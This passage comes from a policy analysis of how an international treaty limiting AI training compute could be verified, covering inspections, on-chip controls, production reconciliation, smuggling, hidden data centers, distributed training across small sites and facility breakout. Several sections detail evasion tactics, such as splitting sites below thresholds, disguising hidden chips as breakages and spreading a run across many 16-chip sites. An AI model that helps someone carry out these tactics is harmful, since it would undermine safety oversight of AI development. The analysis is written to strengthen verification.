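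At a 1,000-chip site, a forbidden run would also take about 12 days. If inspectors visited five of the twenty sites each month, chosen at random, the chance of a visit during those 12 days would be roughly 10%. Visiting every site every 12 days would take 50 visits a month. The devices therefore have to send alerts between visits, but every message that leaves the building could also leak secrets. A meter that can send only one short message a day, with its content agreed in advance, is a reasonable compromise. The visits would serve mainly to catch tampering. With five visits a month, each site would have about a 97% chance of being visited at least once in a year, so a cheat who broke a seal would probably be caught, though perhaps months after the run.

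The 2,500 newer loose chips would be in at least 157 places if no owner had more than 16. MIRI's plan would leave clusters that small alone, so the combination would cover chips that consolidation would not, though not well. If someone brought all 2,500 together, they could finish a forbidden run in under five days, and a location check accurate only to tens of kilometers might not show that the chips had moved. To prevent this, the licences would have to allow less than five days of full-speed work at a time, so every hospital and lab on the list would need frequent renewals.

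### The cost of two systems and the boundary between them

A country that combined the two approaches would pay for both inspectors, meters and a neutral data center, and timing servers, a licensing office and new firmware. The expense is fairly well justified where governments divide chips by the size of the site. In the example, inspectors cover 98% of the chips by visiting 22 sites. Covering the last 2% in person would add at least 157 more places, while adding chips to a location check costs almost nothing.

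Dividing by depth, by contrast, means the country pays for both methods on the same chips, so supporters have to argue that the second method is worth its price. At around $31,000 a chip, the large site holds about $3 billion worth of hardware. If inspectors alone can't show that the chips are obeying the treaty, the operator may have to switch them off, and meters and taps would have to be very expensive to cost more than losing the use of that hardware. The verifier could also save money by installing one meter per rack instead of one per chip, if it accepted a larger margin of error. Under a 10^24 limit, however, the large site has very little room for error.

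Owners can also avoid a stricter tier by keeping each site just below its boundary. If permanent inspectors were required only above 10,000 chips, the owner of the large site could split it into eleven sites of about 9,100. Each could complete a forbidden run between visits, in little more than a day. Baker and colleagues define a cluster by who controls it, so chips under one owner count together wherever they are. This would stop an honest company from avoiding the stricter tier by accident, but a government could hide common ownership behind front companies. The verifier would then have to notice from the chip register that thousands of chips had moved.

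A cheat could also break the rules a little in several tiers at once. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin to prevent this. A verifier checking for two kinds of violation would set the threshold for each at half of the total that matters, so that two violations just under their thresholds can't add up to that total. In the example, the threshold for each of the four groups would be a quarter of the total, or about 70,000 unexplained chip-hours. The large site uses that many chip-hours in 42 minutes.

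## Finding chips that nobody declared

The checks described so far cover only chips the verifier already knows about. Inspectors count the chips that governments declare, and on-chip controls report on chips whose keys the verifier has. If a government leaves 20,000 chips off its declaration, neither method detects them directly. A verifier can look for them by subtracting the number of known chips from the number that factories have made, or by searching for the buildings that house them.

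### Production reconciliation

The subtraction is called production reconciliation:

chips made − chips counted − chips retired − chips destroyed = chips missing

Retired chips are out of use but, unlike destroyed chips, still exist. Suppose a company made a million chips. Inspectors count 960,000 in use and 25,000 in storage, and owners can prove that they destroyed 10,000. The other 5,000 are missing. This count doesn't show where they are, but if the records include serial numbers, the verifier can at least ask each chip's last known buyer.

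The verifier would need a list from the chip's designer, such as Nvidia, of every chip that passed its final test and who bought it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their direct customer, which is often a server assembler and not the company that will run the chips. The designer's list may therefore not show who ends up with a chip, so the verifier would also need the records of the companies that build chips into servers.

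Memory suppliers and packaging plants can show whether the designer's list is complete. Suppose each chip needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a designer reports making a million chips but received 5.2 million stacks. The extra 200,000 stacks are enough for 40,000 unreported chips. The packaging plant could also have ruined them, so it would have to record its failures and let inspectors see the scrap.

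Epoch AI already does a rough version of this with public data. It estimates how many chips each designer made, calculates the wafers, packaging and memory those chips would have needed, and compares the results with estimated supply. Many of the inputs are guesses, because companies rarely disclose how many chips fail in production. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia and AMD report their unsold inventory in dollars, not in number of chips. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

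A treaty could give the verifier the companies' own records, which would remove much of this guesswork. The hardest case is a chip maker whose government wants to cheat. For example, China's government could tell Huawei to leave chips off its list, and no American company's records would reveal it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Foreign memory suppliers could provide a partial check on Huawei until China makes enough memory of its own.

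### What the public numbers can and can't show

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how many chips could be hidden today. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner, leaving 4.5 million untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of those, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. That estimate is their judgement, since they don't calculate how many of the 4.5 million could be traced.

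The figures described as chips are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world total, which makes the total about 20 million. The traced figure is also consistent with Epoch AI's estimates. The five largest American cloud and internet companies own 71% of the total, or about 14.3 million, and adding the estimates for xAI (550,000) and the cloud company CoreWeave (about 850,000) gives 15.7 million.

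The unit matters because inspectors count physical chips. CoreWeave's 850,000 H100-equivalents are about 520,000 chips, since many are newer and faster than the H100. Older chips count for less than one H100-equivalent each. The total is also out of date because it ends with 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the total would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

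Even with the older total, a 1% error is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two very large sites of 100,000 each. Under MIRI's speed assumptions, the two sites together could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run, the highest limit in the treaty proposals, in about two months.

Public estimates are much less accurate than that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its ranges extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for one Amazon chip, the Trainium2, from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed new figures. That cut of about 1.1 million is larger than the number of chips Koopmanschap and Barten think may be unaccounted for worldwide.

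The compute limit determines how accurate the count has to be. The table shows how many missing H100s could break each limit within a year. The last column shows how many chips inspectors would have to pick at random from the makers' lists and try to find for a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones.

| Training limit | Missing H100s that could break it in a year | Share of 20.2 million | Chips to check |
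|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 0.00016% | 1.8 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | 0.0016% | 190,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 32,000 | 0.16% | 1,900 |

Inspectors could easily check 1,900 chips, but checking 1.8 million would take an enormous inspectorate, so reconciliation can't realistically enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP on its own. It could help enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP if the makers' lists were complete and inspectors could explain every chip they failed to find.

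### Broken chips

Broken chips make those explanations difficult. According to Avellar and Grunewald, data centers replace about nine in every 2,000 chips a year because of faults, a failure rate of 0.45%. If the world had 20.2 million physical chips, about 91,000 would fail each year at that rate. In the sample of 1,900, inspectors would be unable to find eight or nine chips because they had broken in the past year, and about three because a cheat had hidden them.

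The true failure rate could be higher for chips that train models around the clock. If 5% failed each year, that would be a million chips, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten's entire unexplained remainder.

Owners also retire working chips when better ones come out. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retirements from its sales totals because sales have grown so fast that old chips make little difference to the world's computing power. That is reasonable for its purpose, but a verifier has to know where the old chips went. CoreWeave had 17,000 chips at the end of 2022, and Epoch AI assumes the company retired about half of them the following year. Some of the retired chips may be in a warehouse, and others may have new owners.

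MIRI's rule that a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction would help only from the day the treaty starts. For chips scrapped earlier, the only evidence would be the owners' own paperwork, which a government that wanted to hide chips could forge convincingly. A country with a tenth of the world's chips could hide about 9,100 of them by falsely reporting one year's worth of breakages, enough to finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in 31 hours.

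Owners could explain missing chips by saying they broke and were thrown away. Governments could make this excuse less useful by asking owners now to keep broken chips or destroy them in front of a witness. This would cost little and wouldn't require a treaty.

### Chips that stop reporting

On-chip controls could automate much of the reconciliation for new chips. If every new chip had to send the verifier an attestation once a day, the maker's list of keys would serve as the production record. By comparing that list with the attestations received, the verifier would know within a day which chips had failed to report and who last owned them, whereas an inspector might not visit for months.

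A chip that goes silent could be hidden, broken, switched off, in a warehouse, or temporarily cut off by a network fault. At an annual failure rate of 0.45%, about 12 chips a day would go silent permanently in a country with a million chips. If the government hid another 12 a day and called them broken, it would have 4,500 hidden chips after a year, enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP run in less than three days. Somebody would have to examine the broken chips to tell them from the hidden ones, which would still require inspectors or at least a place to send dead chips.

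Chips without the function never report, so a missed check-in can't reveal them. Nearly all the chips in Epoch AI's total lack it. Adding it later would require finding the chips through declarations, intelligence work and whistleblowers, which Scher and Thiergart consider less reliable than building controls into new chips at the factory. CSET found that timed replies expose more smuggled chips per dollar than inspections, but only chips with the function can reply.

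Consolidation is the better method for existing chips because a physical count works on a chip of any age. The comparison is closer for new chips. Under consolidation, a cheat has to steal them on the way to an inspected building or remove them later. With operating licences, a stolen chip stops working when its licence runs out, even if nobody finds it.

Even if every chip made from January 2027 had controls, older chips could still train anything they could train in 2026 until they wore out. Their share of the world's computing power would fall to about 16% by the end of 2028 if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, but a cheat needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's total they make up.

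### Searching for the buildings

A verifier that can't find missing chips through records can look for the data centers that house them. AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and large sites need distinctive equipment to remove it. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what is visible from outside sites of three sizes. The last column adds the time each site would need to break the highest limit, which is a thousand times the time needed to break the lowest.

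| Site | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Where else it is common | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 32 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 320 years |

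A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters, less than half a football field. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building stands out in satellite images. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive appearance.

The evidence for a cutoff near 10 MW comes mainly from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centers. It found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. But that is only four sites, and a trained analyst or an intelligence agency might find ones that the program missed. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their cutoff relies on this one analysis and that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort.

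The cutoff is also in megawatts, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. By Epoch AI's estimates of power per chip, 10 MW for computing equipment is enough to run about 6,800 H100s or about 4,800 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Those B200s can do as much computing as roughly 12,000 H100s. Each new generation of chips therefore lets a cheat fit more computing into a building that satellites might miss.

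Electricity records give an independent clue, because most businesses use less power at night but a data center's demand is nearly flat. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have nearly flat demand, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and most of them do ordinary computing. Electricity records are most useful in combination with images, for example if a plain warehouse draws 10 MW. But a foreign verifier needs the power company's cooperation to see the records, and a cheat with its own generators won't appear in them.

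Other methods have similar problems. Aircraft can photograph a building at an angle and from closer than a satellite can, but a country can refuse to let them fly over. Sensors on the ground can pick up vibrations from cooling machinery, even if it is underground, but only if someone already suspects the site and can get near it. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little, because the heavy traffic between chips in a training run stays inside the building.

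Records and inspections may be more useful for finding smaller sites. Epoch AI finds large data centers through news reports, satellite images and its earlier research, then checks them against building permits and company statements. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI admits that some sites are too obscure to find this way, and that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a lot of AI computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests also using the records of companies that sell other specialised data center equipment, and having inspectors check declared data centers for hidden rooms. These methods might still miss a well-guarded or underwater site.

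### When a government is hiding the site

These size limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. A government could put the cooling equipment in a large factory that already has cooling towers, generate its own power, and employ only people it trusts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that under deliberate concealment a verifier can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Scher and colleagues also say that sites above 100,000 are hard to hide.

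Under a 10^27 limit, a single hidden site with 10,000 chips would need more than three years for a forbidden run, which gives spies and whistleblowers time to find it. A site with 100,000 chips would need four months. Under a 10^24 limit, the smaller site could finish in little more than a day. Searching for buildings may therefore be enough to enforce looser limits but not stricter ones. Even looser limits become harder to enforce if a developer can train one model across many small sites.

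Reconciliation also limits how large a hidden site could be, because a site can't contain more chips than are unaccounted for. If a million H100-equivalents are unaccounted for, a hidden site of 100,000 is possible. If better records reduced that number to 5,000, the verifier could stop looking for sites of 10,000 and focus on smaller ones. So it makes sense to improve the count before spending heavily on the search.

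### What smuggling shows

Smuggling shows how many chips can go missing even when governments are looking for them. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar central estimate of 466,000 chips, or about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, three times the 1% error discussed above.

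Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, about 157,000, and scaled the total up for undiscovered cases, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend heavily on what journalists happened to find. The first also depends on a guess at what share of smuggling comes to light, which Epoch AI puts at 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

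Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies, so they are probably among the chips in Epoch AI's data that belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. If so, they could make up about two-thirds of Koopmanschap and Barten's million missing chips.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows that reconciliation can reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's survey of the company's sites had found equipment equivalent to some 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The chips may have gone to China, or Megaspeed may have had them somewhere else, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

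Customs records allow a similar comparison between countries. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for Epoch AI, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If all the servers contained AI chips, the difference would pay for roughly 100,000 chips at about $31,000 each. A verifier could make this comparison without anyone's permission, but only because Chinese customs recorded the goods. A government hiding chips from a treaty partner could leave them out of its records.

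Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a September report for the Washington research group C4ADS, traced three routes into China:

- **Universities and research institutes.** Chinese institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers included the chips in much larger contracts.
- **Shipments through other countries.** Fifty shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
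- **Companies with unclear owners.** Kondi's example is Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and may have owners with ties to China.

The first two routes add up to about $15 million, or around 500 chips, which is roughly 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the total, since they include only chips that documents name explicitly. Smugglers often keep those names out of the documents. In October 2026 Malaysian officials intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is about 390 chips, enough to finish a 10^24 FLOP run in a month.

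A government hiding chips from a treaty would probably be harder to catch than these smugglers, because it needs no buyers. Smugglers have to advertise, which is how journalists find them, and they leave invoices and unhappy customers. But a treaty verifier could demand sales records and enter buildings, while the journalists and researchers behind these estimates had to work mostly from outside. Nobody knows which difference would matter more.

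### What would settle it

The most useful test would be a trial reconciliation, in which Nvidia lists the serial number of every H100 it sold in 2023 and an independent team tries to find the chips. If the team could account for all but 0.1% of them, reconciliation would be accurate enough to help enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP. If 3% stayed missing, the verifier would have to rely mainly on spies and whistleblowers. A smaller trial may already be starting. One company in the Malaysian and Singaporean smuggling investigations has announced an audit of all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

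Large cloud companies could also publish how many chips they scrap each year and what happens to them, which would replace the 0.45% and 5% used above with real figures. A trial of daily check-ins on a few thousand chips would show how many stop checking in for innocent reasons.

Testing the search for buildings would require hiding chips deliberately, because four small sites in one program's sample can't show how well a determined search would do. One government agency could set up clusters of 1,000 and 10,000 chips inside ordinary-looking buildings, and another could try to find them with satellites, power records and interviews. If the searchers regularly found the 1,000-chip clusters, the case for a limit near 10^24 FLOP would be much stronger. If they missed the 10,000-chip clusters, negotiators would have to choose a looser limit or accept that a government could break the stricter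 one without being caught.

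## Training spread across many small sites

Searching for hidden buildings works only if a forbidden training run needs a building large enough to notice. Until a few years ago, training did need such a building, because chips training a model together had to exchange data constantly over fast links. Researchers have since trained single models on distant groups of chips over ordinary internet connections. A cheat could therefore keep every group at 16 chips, the most that the MIRI drafts let an owner hold without declaring them.

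### How distant chips train one model

In ordinary training, the chips exchange their updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Links inside a server can carry more than 500 gigabytes per second, but *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) notes that connections between distant data centers may carry only hundreds of megabits per second. Home uploads are slower, at around 60 megabits per second. At that speed, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), one update to a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days, and the roughly 235,000 updates needed for training would take about 5,000 years.

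In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which makes the exchanges rare:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. It then works out how far its parameters have moved from the starting copy and sends only that difference.
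4. The sites average the differences, use the average to update the starting copy, and begin again from the result.

If sites exchange updates every 500 training steps instead of every step, the traffic between them falls 500-fold. The DiLoCo paper reports only a small loss of quality at that interval. The loss arises because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and it grows with the number of sites.

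### What the recent runs measured

The largest published run of this kind trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Up to 20 sites trained it together, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Strangers could join and leave freely, and at least 70 took part. The sites alternated between computing for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, kept its chips busy 82.1% of the time with a model one-seventh the size. The improvement came largely from compression. Each site sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits, and saved the remainder for later rounds.

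Training can keep chips busy and still gain less from each operation, so the model's quality matters too. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests. The teams used different data, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so better data or methods may have hidden a loss from Covenant-72B's slow links.

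Google has run a cleaner comparison on smaller models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that training split among eight loosely connected groups matched ordinary training at up to 9 billion parameters. Epoch AI had estimated from earlier experiments that eight groups need about 1.5 times as much computing as one to get the same result. The extra computing needed at eight groups is therefore probably modest. Nobody has published a comparable test with a hundred groups.

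### Eight sites, then eighty

Under the speed assumptions behind the 16-chip rule, one site needs two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold in the strictest proposed ban, while eight sites need three months. The last column below extends Epoch AI's penalty by multiplying the time by 1.5 for every eightfold increase in sites.

| Sites of 16 H100s | Total chips | Training total | Time without losses | Time with losses |
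|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 2 years |
| 8 | 128 | 10^24 FLOP | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 80 | 1,280 | 10^25 FLOP | 3 months | 7 months |
| 8,000 | 128,000 | 10^27 FLOP | 3 months | 17 months |

Robi Rahman of MIRI built a simulator for this kind of evasion and expects larger losses. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that seven sites would be about 60% as efficient as a single cluster, and 101 sites about 26%. At 26% efficiency, the 80-site run would take nearly a year. Memory adds a further loss because, in the simplest version of distributed training, each site must hold a complete copy of the model. The model therefore stays small, and much of the extra training does little good. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over 4,706 sites would cost $3.8 billion in hardware and produce a model no better than a single cluster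 could train with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Evading the 10^24 FLOP ban, by contrast, would take two sites and $1.6 million of hardware over two years. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, so the figures for thousands of sites are extrapolations. The estimate for the 10^24 ban needs much less extrapolation, because training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost half the limit. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be about 2,000 times larger than any published run of this kind.

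### What the small sites do to consolidation

The draft by Scher and colleagues would already make the eight sites illegal, because it counts chips working on one job as one cluster and forbids governments to split clusters to avoid the rule. But inspectors have no reason to visit a site with 16 chips. They also can't rely on the draft's other test, a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, because the Covenant sites needed at most a fiftieth of that speed.

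Lowering the threshold from 16 chips to eight would double the number of sites a cheat needs, but at Epoch AI's rate of loss the run would take only about 14% longer. Limiting memory would work better. A site with fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips has slightly less computing power than one with 16 H100s but has 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much. MIRI's proposed limit of 1,280 gigabytes would require such a site to register. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of a 10^25 run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of equal quality. The limit would not affect the cheapest 10^24 run, which uses groups of 16 H100s.

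A developer evading the limits might not need to own the chips either. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that a developer could rent the computing for a small share of the run from each of several cloud companies, much as money launderers split deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Each company would see only a modest customer, so inspectors in every one of those data centers could still miss the run unless the companies compared their records.

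### What they do to on-chip controls

On-chip controls follow the chip, so in principle they work as well at a site with 16 chips as at one with 10,000. Rahman expects fixed sets, which allow fast communication only within a chosen group of chips, to block training spread across many small sites, but that depends on how slow the connection outside the group is. The Commerce Department once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second, which is 16 times what a Covenant site used. Scher and Thiergart suggest a cap of 125 kilobytes per second, which would be far more effective. A compressed Covenant update is about 2 gigabytes, so after 20 minutes of computing, a site would need more than four hours to send its results.

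Licences that limit each chip's total computing have a different problem, because chips at many sites can train together. A regulator could base the allowance on the size of each site, but to limit this kind of training it would have to count every licensed chip in the world. If there were a million, and their combined allowances had to stay below 10^24 FLOP, each chip would get about 17 minutes of work per licence. Attestation seems more promising. Petrie and Aarne propose a waiting period for large amounts of outside data, which would stop a run that has to load other sites' updates every 20 minutes.

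None of this affects chips without the controls, and a cheater can mix old chips with new ones. Douillard and colleagues trained one model on two types of Google chip, with the slowest groups trailing the fastest by 18%. The model matched the quality of one trained with every group waiting for the others. Their system also keeps going when a group drops out. Closing one site would therefore not end a forbidden run. Inspectors would have to raid the suspected sites at the same time.

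### Gaming computers

Consumer graphics cards are the largest pool of hardware that neither method covers. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them from their analysis, and the proposed memory limit counts only the high-bandwidth memory found on specialised chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak and reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second. Epoch AI points out that a network running at that speed could do 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If losses kept growing at the rate used in the table, the useful total would still be nearly 2 × 10^24.

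That is probably generous. Kryś and colleagues caution that protein simulation and AI training are very different kinds of work. A home computer also can't hold a full copy of a large model, so volunteers have to split its layers among their machines, and the company Pluralis Research has done this only with a model of 7.5 billion parameters. A volunteer project must also recruit in public, which makes it easy to find. A government could buy the cards instead of recruiting volunteers.

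The treaty draft's definition of AI chips can include hardware adapted for AI, so a warehouse full of gaming cards could count as a cluster. But Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone could monitor consumer computers in people's homes, and they think it would be wrong to try.

### Better algorithms shrink the job

Gaming computers worry treaty drafters mainly because of what they might be able to train later. Like Scher and colleagues, Rahman assumes that better methods triple training efficiency each year at the current pace of progress. If AI research is restricted, Rahman assumes efficiency improves by 50% a year. The table applies both rates to a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today and shows how many 16-chip sites would be needed to train it in three months, ignoring losses from slow links.

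| Years from now | Sites needed at 3× a year | Sites needed at 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 27 | 54 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 3 | 24 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 1, in one month | 11 |

At the faster rate, developers working under a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP could after five years train models that would take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, more than ten times GPT-4's total. At the slower rate, the equivalent is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

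Research restrictions would therefore do more than any change to the chip threshold, if they worked. The 50% figure is an assumption that Rahman chose after corresponding with the treaty's drafters, and nobody has tested it. Slower progress would also make longer training runs worthwhile. Rahman puts the longest sensible run today at about four and a half months, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer one. Under the restrictions this limit rises to two years, so a cheat could train for longer with fewer chips.

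### Ways to catch or slow a spread-out run

Article VIII of the Scher draft would restrict research on distributed training. That might stop the methods from improving, but the existing ones are public, and Covenant AI has released its model for anyone to download. The restriction would also affect companies that want the technique for ordinary reasons. Google's recent work is meant to keep a few faulty chips from halting a huge run, and several leading developers already train across more than one data center because a single site can't get enough electricity.

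Rahman considers monitoring internet traffic nearly useless for detecting distributed training. A run above 10^25 FLOP needs less than 40 megabits per second at each site, while the average American connection downloads at 310 and uploads at 57. The traffic is encrypted, and a cheater can vary its timing or route it through other servers. Slowing everyone's internet to 10 megabits per second would work better, raising the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP run from about $31 million to $2.8 billion, but no government is likely to do that to its own population.

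Rahman recommends a register of chips with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, the memory limit and short-notice inspections. He rates the register and the whistleblower rewards as highly effective against private groups, but rates none of the four above medium against a state. The register is useful here because a spread-out run wastes computing and so needs more chips than a single cluster would. Comparing the register with production records shows how many chips are missing, wherever they are. Whistleblowers become more useful as the sites multiply, since somebody has to install and repair the machines at each one. Both measures are much weaker against eight sites than against 8,000, which again favours a looser limit if enforcement is the main concern.

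Some critics think governing AI computing is unworkable. Ansari reports Mueller's argument that it is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling nearly all networked computers. Kryś and colleagues disagree, because low-communication methods let people use scattered chips without reducing the number they need. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that training runs over the internet were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest ordinary runs. They were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade. That gap offers little reassurance for a treaty, because the treaty's limit may be far below the frontier.

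Both methods are easier to defend as ways to gain time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, halving the chip threshold offsets less than eight months of progress. If efficiency grows 50% a year, it offsets about 20 months. Chips with reliable controls could gain more time, provided they replace older chips before the computing needed falls to what the remaining older chips can supply.

### Experiments that would settle it

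The losses from slow links are the easiest part to measure. A laboratory could train the same model on the same data once in one cluster, once across eight 16-chip sites and once across a hundred. At a hundred sites, Rahman's simulator implies an efficiency of about 26%, while Epoch AI's rate of loss implies about 41%. If the real efficiency were 5%, the 80-site run would take five years and the 16-chip rule would hold at 10^25 FLOP. The 10^24 limit would probably remain vulnerable, because Google's results suggest small losses at eight groups.

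Detection needs a separate trial. One team would run a permitted model at eight ordinary-looking addresses while another, with access to chip sales, electricity records and internet companies' data, tried to find the sites. The searchers shouldn't know the cities or the start date.

The speed at which algorithms would improve under a treaty is the hardest thing to predict. Governments could get some evidence by giving several research teams 16 chips each for a year and asking them to reduce the computing needed to reach a given test score. If the teams came close to a threefold reduction, a limit on chips alone would fail within a few years, however accurately governments counted the chips. If the teams made little progress, that would suggest algorithmic improvement depends on large experiments, which a compute limit would also restrict.

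## Seizing a facility or breaking a chip's keys

A government that hides chips or scatters a training run is trying to cheat without leaving the treaty. It could instead leave openly, by expelling the inspectors and using the chips in its declared facilities for forbidden training. Arms control specialists call this breakout, and it is the worst failure of consolidation. The worst failure of on-chip controls is less visible and happens when someone steals the secret keys the controls depend on or alters the chips to disable the controls.

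### How fast a seized site could train

Take a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, as MIRI does for its 16-chip rule:

100,000 chips × 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second × 0.5 ≈ 10^20 operations per second

| Training total | Time at the site | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 17 minutes | Limit on further training of existing models in the Scher draft |
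| 10^24 FLOP | Under 3 hours | Strictest proposed ban on new training |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.3 days | Training of GPT-4 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12 days | Common trigger for government scrutiny in 2024 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 4 months | Loosest proposed ban |

The 17-minute figure matters because a government could start from an existing model. Developers have openly released many large models, and Scher and colleagues say governments can't stop people from running them. Their proposal would forbid only large amounts of further training.

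The times in the table cover only the computing. The government would also need people who can run training at this scale. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, who headed an Amazon research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing to build a frontier model. Few of them may live in the country that breaks out.

It could gather training data and write the code in advance, and counting chips would not reveal this preparation. It could also test the code on a small cluster, though problems often appear only when tens of thousands of chips work together. Electricity is less of an obstacle because a working data center already has its supply. By Epoch AI's estimates of power per chip, the site's computing equipment would need about 150 megawatts.

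Inspectors could make rewiring the network the slowest step after a seizure by dividing the site in advance into pods of 128 chips with slow links between them. The government would then have to reconnect about 780 pods, and would need the switches and cables in stock. Rewiring would almost certainly take longer than the three hours needed for a 10^24 FLOP run, and might take longer than 12 days. A rule against storing fast network equipment in the country would lengthen the delay.

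A well-prepared government might therefore need days or weeks. Nuclear breakout has been much slower. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested its first bomb in 2006.

Nobody knows whether a 12-day run would produce anything dangerous. If a dangerous model takes at least 10^27 FLOP, outsiders have four months to respond. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, two years of progress would cut that to 13 days. A country with more chips would also finish a run sooner. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest American cloud and internet companies own more than twelve times as much AI computing power as it traced to China, so China would have more reason than the United States to worry about a sudden breakout by the other side.

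### What other governments could do in that time

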